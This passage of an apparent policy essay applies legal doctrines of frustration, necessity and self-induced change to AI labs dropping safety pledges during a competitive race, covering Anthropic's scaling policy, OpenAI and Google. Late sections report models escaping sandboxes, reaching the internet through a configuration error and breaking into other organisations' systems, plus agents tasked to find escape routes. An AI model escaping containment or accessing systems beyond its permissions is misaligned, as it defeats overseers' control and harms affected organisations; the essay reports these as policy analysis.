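Even if the race was coming anyway, the lab is responsible for the eighteen months in which there would have been no race without it. A murderer is likewise responsible for the years the victim lost, even though the victim would have died eventually.

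If the lab's pledge requires it to pause in month 12, the race it cites is self-induced, because without its launch there would have been no race by then. If the pledge first requires a pause in month 24, there would have been a race by then anyway. A lab that abandons its pledge for good in month 12 can't justify this by saying that it would have had a proper excuse six months later, because that excuse would at most have allowed it to drop the pledge then.

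Even in month 24, the lab cannot rely on every feature of the race. The race is 24 months old, but without the launch it would be only six months old, and the rivals might have raised less money and cut less testing. Lord Denning made a similar comparison in *The Eugenia*, the Suez Canal case. If a race makes pauses futile only after a year, the lab's excuse begins in month 30, not month 18.

The effects could last even longer if others would have used the quiet period well. Governments might have passed a law in those eighteen months that would have made the later race milder. The lab would then have helped cause the race's extra intensity even after month 30. It could also prolong the effects by launching again and pushing the race further ahead of where it would have been.

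In practice, nobody knows when a race would otherwise have started. Suppose the evidence makes delays of six, eighteen and thirty months equally likely, so the average is still eighteen. In month 12, the chance that there would have been no race without the launch is two thirds, because only the shortest delay would have ended by then. By month 24, it has fallen to one third. A judge who asks what is more likely than not would treat the race as self-induced in month 12 but not in month 24.

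The range is at least as wide for ChatGPT, since it probably sped up the surge of investment by more time than it sped up Google's first public chatbot. A lab that relies on the average hides that these are different changes with different dates.

### Every lab cites the others

Ash says it is allowed to race because a pause would be futile while Birch is racing, and Birch says the same about Ash. Both are right about what the other is doing. If this is a good excuse, both are allowed to race, and they keep the excuse as long as they do, even though neither would have had it if both had paused.

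Each lab's excuse therefore depends on other labs racing, which the same excuse permits them to do. The excuses are consistent, and each lab may be describing its situation accurately. But the excuse would justify any race already under way, however it began, so it cannot show that the labs were entitled to be in one.

In his 1988 draft, Parfit discusses a similar case from the philosopher Donald Regan. Two people must each choose between two acts without communicating. The result is best if both choose one act, second-best if both choose the other, and bad if they choose differently. Once both have settled on the second-best act, each would make things worse by changing alone. Parfit accepts that each is then doing the right thing given what the other does, although together they could have done better.

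He does not conclude that they should settle for second-best. Each should predict what the other will do, and if both know that they want the best result, it is the obvious one to aim for. Even if each thinks the other is equally likely to aim for either result, aiming for the best has the better expected outcome.

We can assign invented values to the outcomes in the labs' version of this choice: 10 if both pause, 4 if both race and 0 if only one pauses. If *p* is the probability that Birch will pause, Ash can expect 10*p* from pausing and 4(1 − *p*) from racing. Pausing is better if *p* is more than two sevenths, or about 29 per cent.

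Ash may reply that pausing alone would be much worse than this, because a careless rival would take the lead. If a lone pause is worth −20 and the other values stay the same, Ash should pause only if it thinks Birch is at least 71 per cent likely to pause too. So the argument that a pause is futile depends on how bad a lone pause would be and how likely the others are to stop.

Labs influence how likely their rivals are to race. Whenever Ash announces that it will not pause alone, Birch has a reason to expect Ash to race and becomes less likely to pause. Ash can then cite Birch's behaviour as evidence that Ash was right. This can happen before anyone has begun to race, if each lab knows that the others have the same excuse and therefore expects them to race. Anthropic likewise relied on a prediction about its rivals when it dropped its pause pledge.

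A lab has a better excuse if at least one rival would race no matter what everyone else did. The lab could cite that rival without arguing in a circle, because the rival's conduct would not depend on the same excuse. But it isn't enough to show that the rival is racing now, because it may, like the lab, be racing only because others are.

A lab can find out whether its rivals would race anyway by offering to pause if they pause too. Parfit calls this a joint conditional agreement and warns that large groups can seldom achieve one. There are few leading AI labs, so an agreement is easier to propose, though perhaps no easier to check. If all the rivals accept and keep their word, no lab can still use the others' racing as an excuse. If Birch refuses while the other three are willing to pause, Ash can point to that refusal, but Birch can't claim it had to race because the others would not stop.

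## Would the labs' plea pass the legal tests?

None of the labs' pleas would pass every test. They would all fail the choice test, because each lab could still have done what it had pledged. They would pass the breach test, which treaty law uses, because no lab clearly broke a promise by launching a product. Under the contribution test, OpenAI's plea would probably fail and Google's would probably pass, while the evidence on Anthropic is too thin to say.

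### The pleas and the results

OpenAI made its plea in December 2024, when it cited other companies' spending as a reason to replace a structure built around a non-profit and capped returns. It did not ask to be released from its Charter promise to assist a careful rival. Anthropic made its plea in February 2026, when it withdrew its pledge to pause. Google mentioned a global competition in February 2025, when it dropped its ban on AI weapons.

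Google matters here mainly as a lab that reacted to someone else's launch, and ChatGPT has little to do with weapons, so the table also includes an invented plea. It supposes that Google pledged in 2018 to keep its product reviews at full length and blamed ChatGPT when it shortened them in the winter of 2022–23. A plea "passes" a test if the test does not bar it.

| | OpenAI's structure | Anthropic's pause pledge | Google's weapons ban | Google's reviews (invented pledge) |
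|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the change come after the pledge? | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Had it happened when the lab cited it? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was it outside the risks the pledge was meant to withstand? | Doubtful | No in 2023, arguable from October 2024 | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Breach test | Passes | Passes, unless an unwritten promise counts | Passes | Passes |
| Contribution test | Probably fails | Unclear | Probably passes | Passes |
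| Choice test | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

### Which changes came after the promise?

A lab cannot escape its pledge by citing circumstances that already existed when it made the pledge. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. By the time Anthropic issued its first RSP in September 2023, Google had reacted with its code red, Microsoft had made its second large investment in OpenAI, and GPT-4 was on sale. The race was already under way when Anthropic pledged to pause, so Anthropic can rely only on whatever intensified it afterwards.

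The same cut-off excludes some of the conduct that Anthropic's critics cite. In the European Medicines Agency's case, Smith confined self-induced frustration to what a party does after making the contract. On that approach, Claude 3 Opus and the models that followed it count against Anthropic's plea, but the founders' work on GPT-3 and the company's pitch to investors in spring 2023 do not.

It is less obvious which version of the promise to start from. Anthropic republished its commitment in October 2024, March 2025 and May 2025. If each version renewed the promise, Anthropic must point to a change of circumstances in the nine months between 14 May 2025 and 24 February 2026. The Canadian appeal judges reasoned this way about the fishing company, which had renewed its hire of the trawler when it already knew about the licensing law. A later starting date would also remove Claude 3 Opus from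 the case against Anthropic, but Anthropic would lose more than it gained, because it could no longer cite most of the race's intensification since 2023.

Anthropic could answer that the 2025 updates were amendments rather than new promises, and the May update did mostly narrow one security standard. But someone who took a job there in the summer of 2025 because of the policy read the May text, so for that person the promise can hardly date from 2023.

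*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) makes the later starting date awkward for Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, writes that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, since roughly February 2025. So at least one person working on the policy probably thought the commitment was a mistake before Anthropic republished it that spring. He adds that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery, and that he saw the revision first and foremost as a way to fix design flaws. Those flaws may be a good reason to regret the promise, but they are not a change of circumstances if they were there from the start.

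Karnofsky was giving his own views, but Anthropic's public explanation sounded more like a legal plea. According to Firstpost, the company told *Business Insider* that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. A newspaper similarly attributed the decision to competitive pressure, which the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considered oversimplified but not wrong.

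### Can a forecast release anyone?

When Anthropic dropped the pledge, it conceded that no lab had yet paused while others carried on. A party can raise a change in court before it happens. Smith heard the European Medicines Agency's case before Brexit and was willing to decide whether Brexit would end the lease. But even if the agency had won, it would have stayed bound by the lease, and owed rent, until Brexit took place. A plea of necessity is no easier to make, since the peril must be imminent, and the International Court of Justice found that Hungary's was not.

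By analogy, Anthropic could have announced that it would consider itself released from its commitment if it paused and its rivals continued, but it could not claim that release before this happened.

Karnofsky gives practical reasons for acting early. He reports that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next capability thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the matching security ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He also thought a last-minute change would encourage other labs to lower their standards more than a considered revision would.

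These are good reasons to give people notice. They also suggest that Anthropic changed its policy because the pledge was about to apply, which is when anyone who promises to pause should expect the promise to become inconvenient.

### Promising to hold back in a race

A mountain guide promises her clients that she will turn back at two o'clock, however close they are to the summit. She makes the promise because she knows she will be tempted to continue if other parties do. At two o'clock, the other parties keep climbing. She could say that circumstances had changed if an avalanche blocked the way down, but not because other parties kept climbing, since that is the situation she made the promise for.

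A pledge to pause is like the guide's promise if its purpose was to restrain a lab when others did not restrain themselves. The first RSP supports that reading. In 2023, Anthropic measured a model's danger against what people could find by other means, so a model might need fewer safeguards if the dangerous information became widely available. A footnote excluded rival language models from this comparison to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic added that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk from its own models acceptable.

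The footnote dealt with how to classify models, a narrower subject than when to pause, but its reasoning is general. The competitor clause of October 2024 reversed that reasoning. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards because, if a rival was dangerous, Anthropic would add little to the total risk. The argument from purpose is therefore strong against the 2023 pledge and weaker against the later versions, which included an exception for at least one kind of race.

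Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disputes that a voluntary pause was ever a core goal. He says they wanted to push companies to build safeguards, try out practices that regulators might later adopt, and spread agreement about the risks. On this account, Anthropic resembles the people who hired rooms to watch the coronation procession, because the regulation it hoped for never came, just as the procession did not.

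This is probably the best form of Anthropic's plea, but the coronation cases depended on a purpose that both sides shared. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers use, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. People who heard that would have thought the policy's purpose was the pause. Karnofsky also says he is still excited about all three of his original goals, so by his own account the purpose has not failed. Another commenter argued that leading developers can help create the political will for regulation, which would make them partly responsible for its absence.

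OpenAI has a similar problem with foresight. It warned of a race in its Charter and expected to need substantial resources, so it foresaw the kind of change it later cited, though perhaps not that it would need hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if nobody could have predicted the amount, extra expense alone doesn't usually release anyone from a commitment. Google adopted its weapons ban after a protest about work for the Pentagon. The ban addressed governments' demand for military AI, although Google might say that it had not foreseen how tense international relations would become.

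### Did any launch break a duty?

The breach test matters only if a launch broke an obligation the lab owed to the people who received its pledge. In its Charter, OpenAI expressed concern about a race but did not promise to avoid starting one. It promised to stop competing only if a careful rival came close to AGI, and that promise did not restrict its launches before then. Google also does not seem to have broken any of its four bans by announcing Bard in a hurry.

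Anthropic may have had two relevant duties. The first comes from its supposed promise not to push the frontier of capabilities. If Anthropic made that promise, Claude 3 Opus probably broke it, and Anthropic could not rely on whatever part of the race resulted. The old argument about what its staff said therefore matters legally. The commenter who heard about the mast had been asking employees about this promise, and recalls that the employees contrasted any vague promises about capabilities with the RSP, which they called an explicit commitment. If that memory is accurate, it weakens the case for a duty to stay behind the frontier and strengthens the case that the RSP was binding.

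The other possible duty appears in the 2023 policy, where Anthropic promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause" if one proved necessary. Of the pledges discussed here, this comes closest to a promise to preserve the conditions for keeping it. If Anthropic had taken on commitments that made any pause ruinous, it would have broken this promise and could not have used the resulting pressure as an excuse. But the promise concerned Anthropic's own money rather than its rivals' behaviour, and in 2026 the company did not plead that it could not afford to stop. By May 2025, the corresponding passage of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* covered internal procedures and exercises for a pause and no longer mentioned finances.

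New laws could create legal duties that the labs' pledges do not. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a European code of practice. It left the practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also addresses the Californian requirements in separate documents. Where a law obliges a lab to follow what it publishes, a launch without the published safeguards could breach a legal duty. This gives labs a reason to keep the legally required document modest and put more ambitious commitments in the voluntary one, where competition is most likely to weaken them.

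Article 62(2)(b) therefore does not stop a lab from citing a race it started by launching a lawful product, unless the launch broke a promise. A general duty of good faith would block the plea of a lab that launched a product to escape its pledge, but there is no evidence that any lab did. Under Article 62, the pleas would instead fail on the conditions in paragraph 1. OpenAI and Google would struggle to show that they had not foreseen the change, and Anthropic would struggle to show that any change had occurred.

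### Could the labs have stopped?

Labs can pause, as OpenAI has since done. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It was also holding back its largest planned run. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI later said that it had suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and that this had set it back against competitors. OpenAI described this as the kind of decision it has to make without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards.

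That is close to the situation Anthropic had cited as its reason for not committing to a pause. OpenAI had suffered serious security incidents, which gave it its own reasons to stop, but uncertainty about its rivals did not prevent it from stopping.

Karnofsky acknowledges that Anthropic had a choice. He describes a long pause as one of the few ways to meet the next security standard, but writes that slowing down like this would not be a good idea for Anthropic "on the merits". He may be right, but Lord Wright would still have called Anthropic's decision an election, as he did when the fishing company chose which boats to license.

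The best reply is about the length of the pause. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks and Anthropic's later delay about six, whereas Karnofsky had years in mind. When Anthropic announced the policy in 2023, it spoke of pausing temporarily. A halt of several years might be radically different from that, as English judges require. But the halt would be long even if Anthropic had no competitors, because it is very hard to protect a model from state hackers. Anthropic had also warned in 2023 that meeting the higher safety levels might take "research or technical breakthroughs", and nobody can predict when those will happen. Competition makes the wait more expensive, but English law does not count extra expense as frustration.

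Google and OpenAI are easier to judge. No foreign government's AI programme stops an American company from declining weapons work. Google could have kept its full-length reviews and released Bard later. OpenAI could have kept its structure and raised less money, and in May 2025 it did decide to leave the non-profit in control.

Every lab fails the choice test, but the test may be too strict for lab pledges. The English cases were about promises to do something, such as carry a drilling rig, which a shortage can make impossible. Most lab pledges are promises to refrain from something, which is almost always possible. Applied literally, the test would make such pledges nearly unconditional, even if keeping one would bankrupt the lab. The UNIDROIT hardship rule suits them better, but none of the three labs offered to renegotiate with the people to whom it made its pledge.

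### How much did each lab contribute?

OpenAI's plea concerned its rivals' spending, and the evidence that OpenAI contributed to the race is strongest there. ChatGPT's success led companies and investors to pay for models they had been reluctant to fund. The *Urbaser* version of the contribution test depends on foresight, so under it OpenAI has a better defence for ChatGPT, whose success surprised it, than for GPT-4, whose likely effect on the race it had studied. By December 2024 many other companies had made their own spending decisions, so it is uncertain how much OpenAI contributed to the total, but its contribution would be hard to call incidental.

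Google's two pleas are stronger. Google provoked the founding of OpenAI by buying DeepMind, and it published the transformer, but it did both before 2018 and so before either pledge. After that, it held its chatbots back until ChatGPT appeared. It launched Gemini 3, which alarmed OpenAI, nine months after dropping the weapons ban. There is also little evidence that Google did more than other large technology companies to cause the international competition it cited.

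For Anthropic, the result depends on which fact it relies on. If it means that the race had become more intense, its own launches since 2023 probably contributed, although rivals were building similar products anyway. If it means that some rival would ignore a pause, its launches may have little to do with that rival's behavior. Karnofsky writes that certain companies slightly behind the frontier would treat a unilateral pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". If such a company would race whatever Anthropic did, Anthropic would have an excuse that did not depend on its own conduct, but Karnofsky declines to name the companies, so outsiders cannot check.

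With so little evidence, much depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the English rule in *Joseph Constantine*, the labs' critics would have to prove fault, although the labs hold most of the evidence. A lab also decides whether its own plea succeeds, so it should at least have to disclose its board papers and forecasts from before each launch.

Making the lab prove everything would be too harsh, because nobody can prove how rivals would have behaved if a product had never existed. The American prevention doctrine divides the burden of proof more fairly. Critics would have to prove only that the lab contributed materially to the race, and the lab would then have to show that its conduct made no difference. Under that rule, the public record is already enough to shift the burden to OpenAI on spending. Anthropic's critics would first have to connect particular launches to particular decisions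 by its rivals.

### Pledges that already mention rivals

A lab that follows a competitor clause needs no excuse, but Anthropic chose not to use its own. Karnofsky explains that he expected nobody to be alarmed if Anthropic used it. The evidence would probably fall into what he calls a "grey zone", in which Anthropic could neither show that the risk was low nor convince others that it was high. Rivals would then conclude that a lab can drop a commitment once it becomes inconvenient.

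Anthropic wrote that clause, so it can hardly claim a wider release than the clause allows. The clause covered only rivals that seriously endangered the world, which suggests that Anthropic accepted the risk of milder competition. METR's original suggestion, which Karnofsky quotes, was narrower still. A lab could continue only after exhausting other ways to prevent the danger, and it had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

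Anthropic did reserve the power to amend the policy. A commenter on LessWrong objected that nobody has committed to anything if they can change the commitment at any time. The policy could still bind Anthropic until it announced a new one, but if the power to amend had no limits, Anthropic had given its audience little assurance in 2023. The 2023 text suggests that the power was limited, because Anthropic expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a safety level or adjusting its tests. If so, Anthropic needed an excuse for going beyond those limits. Karnofsky replied in the same discussion that he would always have expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specifics about who promised what or who relied on it.

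The problem of self-induced change can also arise within a pledge that has a clause about rivals. Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to delay a highly capable model if it has no close competitor, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Suppose Anthropic has such a lead and releases the model too early, and a rival catches up within three months by studying the model. The release broke the duty to delay, so under the prevention doctrine Anthropic could not rely on the loss of its lead.

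Now suppose Anthropic keeps the model to itself but publishes a paper on how it works, and the rival catches up just as fast. The appendix restricts development and deployment but does not mention publication. A judge might imply a duty not to give the lead away, since Anthropic says commitments like these may help to avoid a race to the bottom. But if Anthropic had published for ordinary scientific reasons, it would probably not be in breach, and the duty to delay would lapse.

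The exception for less careful rivals in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves a similar gap. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this exception. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* otherwise commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. The prevention doctrine would stop OpenAI from using the exception only if OpenAI's own launch had provoked the careless rival and that launch was itself a breach, for example because OpenAI had not yet minimised the risks. It would not stop OpenAI if the rival was responding to a safe and popular product.

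### A clause that excludes self-made competition

A lab that wanted to close these gaps could add a term along the following lines.

> We may lower a safeguard because of a competitor only while that competitor runs a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. We may not rely on a competitor's conduct if, after the date of this pledge, we contributed substantially to it through a launch, announcement or publication, and we expected it or should have expected it. This applies even if we broke no rule. We may still rely on conduct that we can show would have happened by then anyway. Before each major launch we will record how we expect competitors to respond, and we will publish the record if we invoke this clause. An independent reviewer will decide whether we have met these conditions.

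Suppose a lab adopts this clause and launches a new agent in January. It records a prediction that a particular rival will rush out a copy by summer with half the usual testing. In June the rival does so. The lab must keep its safeguards, because it predicted this and launched anyway. If the rival had already announced in December that it would release the same product in June with the same reduced testing, the lab could use the clause, because its launch did not change the rival's plans.

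One objection is that every successful product provokes competitors, so the clause would never be available. Diamond made a similar complaint about necessity. The foresight requirement partly answers this objection, because a lab can expect rivals to compete without expecting them to drop their safeguards. The lab would also remain free to launch, and would lose only the right to cite the consequences later.

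The forecasts are a weaker point, because a lab that may have to publish its predictions has a reason to write bland ones. The words "should have expected" only partly solve this. Outside forecasters, whom OpenAI used before GPT-4, would be harder to influence. The clause might also discourage labs from publishing safety research that also helps rivals, and a lab could reasonably add an exception for that.

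Labs may not want to accept such a term, but Anthropic has accepted a stricter one. Its 2023 footnote excluded rivals' models from the comparison, regardless of who had provoked them. The wording of its current policy hints at the same limit. When Anthropic argues that its models add little to the total danger, it compares them with risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", a phrase kept in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A risk that Anthropic had provoked would have been avoidable. In version 3.0, Anthropic also committed to trying not to weaken the goals in its published safety roadmap simply because it could not achieve them. It could make the same commitment about goals that its own launches have made harder to reach.

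## Should a lab that fed the race keep a pledge if keeping it would now do harm?

A lab may be right to break a pledge to pause if pausing alone would make the world more dangerous, even if the lab helped start the race that created that risk. It would then owe something for having put itself in that position. The claim that any lab is in that position depends on predictions about its rivals, which the pauses of 2026 only partly support.

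A lab can accept that it fed the race and that changed circumstances haven't released it from its pledge, and still argue that it should not pause. It can argue that less careful developers would take the lead, leaving the public in more danger than before. Its launches may have been reckless, but doing harm now would not make up for them. The lab can add that the people the pledge protects would ask it to keep going if they understood the situation.

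A lab that argues this way can admit that the pledge still binds it, just as a father who misses a meeting to take his child to hospital can admit that he was obliged to attend. Anthropic used similar reasoning in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but to withdraw its pledge rather than to justify breaking it.

### What the argument assumes

A pause by one lab does harm only if its rivals keep going and at least one less careful rival is close enough to overtake it. Losing the lead must also add more danger from AI than the pause removes.

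Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are usually a few months apart and six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. An American lab that paused for six months might therefore lose its lead, but probably to another American lab. Amodei's warning that authoritarian states must not build AI first is a reason against a long halt by the whole American industry, but a much weaker one against a pause by one company whose American rivals carry on.

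Commentators disagree about how much danger China would pose even if every American lab halted. thezvi argues that the United States has other ways to restrain Chinese developers and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Anthropic itself has written that democracies hold a "substantial lead in compute", which it calls the most important ingredient of frontier models. In *America First*, the newsletter writer mtslive speculates that slowing American labs would also slow developers of open models elsewhere.

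It is harder to say which labs are less careful. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures between July and September 2026 that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic announced its three cases after reviewing 141,000 test runs. Google did not disclose its May break-ins until September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. This suggests that Anthropic was more open than Google, but not that it had better control of its models.

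Two rival labs can't both be right that pausing would hand the lead to the other, less careful lab. If OpenAI is less careful than Anthropic, a pause by OpenAI would hand the lead to a more careful lab, which is a reason for OpenAI to pause.

Anthropic argues that it should stay in front because a leader can pull other labs towards safer practices. But Amodei says in a footnote that a company that isn't leading can still do this to some extent, though less powerfully. Anthropic's own history supports him. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article in the Tech Trenches newsletter, reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, by the commentator Karpf (2026), still described Anthropic as winning the race that September. A lab gives up less of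 its lead by holding back a product than by stopping training, though, since it can keep improving a model that it doesn't sell.

The value of a pause depends on what the lab would do with the time. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but that another year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He is arguing for a coordinated slowdown, but a lab that delays alone can at least make its own models safer and harder to steal.

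Whether a pause is worthwhile depends partly on its length. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of a catastrophe is 5 per cent if the careful lab keeps its lead and 8 per cent if a rival takes it. A six-week pause with a 10 per cent chance of losing the lead adds 0.3 percentage points to the expected risk, so it is worthwhile if the safety work done in those weeks removes half a point. A two-year pause that is certain to lose the lead adds three points. The safety work would then have to remove more than three, which is difficult for a lab whose models are no longer the most dangerous.

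The 5 per cent in this example also needs defending. The lone-pause argument depends on the careful lab being able to continue with reasonable safety, and thezvi complains that Amodei asserts this about Anthropic without explaining why he believes it. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. If these employees are right, the public gains little from having the careful lab in front.

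### What happened when labs paused

OpenAI's August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Heath (2026) adds in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources to safety work. The September pause came after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. KTVU reports that OpenAI had also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns.

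Rivals kept releasing models when one lab paused or delayed its work. Tech Trenches dates Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5 to 22 September, two days after OpenAI's pause began. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published on Freedom Bunker, a site that mostly reposts other outlets' articles, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. One of these, Neon, came out while Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model. OpenAI had also resumed releases by late November, when thezvi's newsletter *AI #196* mentioned its release of Astra 6.2.

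This evidence that rivals would ignore a longer pause is weaker than it looks. Anthropic must have finished Opus 5.5 before OpenAI's September pause began, and an 11-day halt was too short for anyone to change many plans. Rivals also had little chance to react to Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches first found it among the risks to investors in the share prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, and Amodei's essay about it did not appear until 30 November. No leading lab has yet announced a pause months ahead and invited the others to join.

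Labs sometimes copy each other's restraint. When Amodei promised on 12 September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman agreed within hours to do the same at OpenAI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller concession than stopping training, and Google's autumn releases give little sign that it had slowed down.

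### Could a lab pause for longer?

OpenAI's 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, gives no figure for what the company's September pause cost. Anthropic's delay did not visibly alarm investors. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company raised $81 billion in November in the largest stock market listing on record, and that its prospectus had already mentioned the delay. Its shares rose on the day Amodei's essay appeared, though Tech Trenches notes that an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

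The share price is weak evidence about a longer pause, because a delay in training reduces a company's sales only once the missing model would have gone on the market. The Chinese-language UA.News article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* cites an estimate that the effects of extending Anthropic's delay past January might not appear until the second half of 2027.

Critics point out that the pauses were only partial. According to UA.News, Amodei wrote in a footnote that smaller internal research continued and would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic also released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, while its next training run was on hold. But the 2023 pledge required Anthropic to pause training more powerful models, not to stop selling the ones it had. A lab that still has products to sell can pause training for much longer than one that shuts down completely,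 so partial pauses like these make a longer one look more feasible.

The harder problem is that a pledged pause has no fixed length. In September OpenAI was looking for ways out of its research systems and could close the ones it found. But Karnofsky expected that the security Anthropic had pledged could take years to achieve, and a lab can't tell its staff or investors when a pause of that kind will end. If rivals are three months behind, a lab may keep its lead through a six-week pause but will almost certainly lose it during a two-year one.

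The pauses of 2026 are therefore evidence that a lab can stop alone, but they don't show that it could stop for years. Labs have hardly tried anything in between, such as a pause of several months that they review at intervals and end if a careless rival is about to pull ahead. The lone-pause argument doesn't excuse labs from trying this, because it justifies avoiding only the part of a pause that would do harm. Venezuela likewise had to pay its railway debt as soon as it could. Anthropic's delay may become a test of this kind of pause, since Amodei has said he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with the progress by January.

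Labs could also pause together. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman raised the idea at a staff meeting in September. Rivals may find it difficult to agree, and agreeing may be illegal, because competition authorities could treat a joint slowdown as collusion. According to UA.News, OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal.

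Governments could remove that obstacle but have shown little interest. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's AI development. Eleven weeks after the proposal, Ya Libnan's article found no new laws and no real enforcement. This helps the labs' case, because a lab that would join a general pause but can't lawfully arrange one has a better reason for not pausing than a lab that never asked.

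### Judging the act apart from the earlier fault

Suppose the argument's assumptions hold for some lab, so that a pause would do harm. Criminal lawyers have worked out how to treat a similar case, in which someone makes the right choice in an emergency he created.

A camper carelessly leaves a fire burning in dry weather. It spreads towards a village, and he can stop it only by burning a farmer's wheat field to clear a gap in its path. He burns the field and the village survives.

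Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962, covers such choices. Under subsection (1), the camper is justified if he believed he had to burn the field to avoid a harm, and if that harm was greater than the one the broken law aims to prevent. Under subsection (2), someone who was reckless or negligent in bringing about the situation cannot use this defence against a charge that requires only that degree of fault. The careless camper can therefore use it against a charge of intentionally destroying the crop, but a court can convict him of destroying the crop negligently if the law makes that an offence.

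The result is awkward because the court convicts the camper for burning the field, which everyone wanted him to do. In "Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense" (1985), the American criminal law scholar Paul Robinson proposed judging the two acts separately. The camper would have a full defence for burning the field but would be liable for leaving the campfire, with the seriousness depending on his state of mind when he left it. If he was careless about the danger to nearby crops, he would be liable for careless destruction. If he let the fire spread to have an excuse for burning the field, he would be liable for deliberate destruction, even though burning it had become necessary by then.

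Under Robinson's approach, breaking the pledge is judged by whether it would be right today, and the earlier launch by what the lab expected at the time. OpenAI would then be less to blame for launching ChatGPT than for launching GPT-4, as under the *Urbaser* test. No lab seems to have wanted an excuse, as the camper did.

The lab made its pledge before the launch. That gives its audience an extra complaint about the launch, but it doesn't give them a reason to want the harmful pause.

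International law has a similar idea in Article 27 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, which covers what a state still owes after it successfully pleads necessity or a similar excuse. The obligation revives when the excuse ends, and the article leaves open "the question of compensation for any material loss" that the state's act caused. The Commission did not say when compensation is due. In the Danube case, Hungary conceded that it would have to compensate its partner even if necessity excused its conduct. But the *LG&E* tribunal left investors to bear their losses for the period when it excused Argentina.

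The case for payment seems stronger when the state helped to create the emergency, since the other side would otherwise bear the cost of something it didn't cause. Article 27 will not normally apply to a state that contributed substantially, because Article 25 bars that state from pleading necessity. The state then owes full reparation, so its earlier conduct affects how much it has to pay.

### What a lab would owe

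This suggests that a lab which fed the race may be justified in breaking its pledge if keeping it would do harm, but that the lab still owes something for having helped make breaking it necessary.

A lab that breaks a pledge to pause can't compensate people in the ordinary way. A farmer can put a price on lost wheat, but the people who relied on the pledge mostly lost some protection against a risk, and nobody can say how much each of them lost. The lab can best make up for this by reducing that risk in other ways.

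Because the pledge still binds the lab, the lab should first say openly that it is breaking it, instead of rewriting the text to permit what it plans to do. It should also say, as far as it safely can, which rivals it is worried about and how its own launches may have affected them. Someone who took a job at the lab because of the pledge could then judge whether the explanation was true.

A lab that fed the race should also help to end it. It could offer to pause if its rivals do, fund technology that lets labs check each other's compliance, or support laws that would restrict its own work. Its help has to include giving up something it would rather keep, such as computing power, senior staff or part of its lead. A proposal that would mainly protect the lab's position should not count as repair. On Robinson's approach, a lab would owe more if it had foreseen its rivals' response, and a lab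 that contributed more to the race should do more to end it.

Finally, the lab needs outside checks, because it has a commercial interest in concluding that a pause would do harm. An independent reviewer should examine the lab's evidence about its rivals and repeat the review every few months, since breaking the pledge is justified only while keeping it would do harm.

### The July letter and Amodei's September essay

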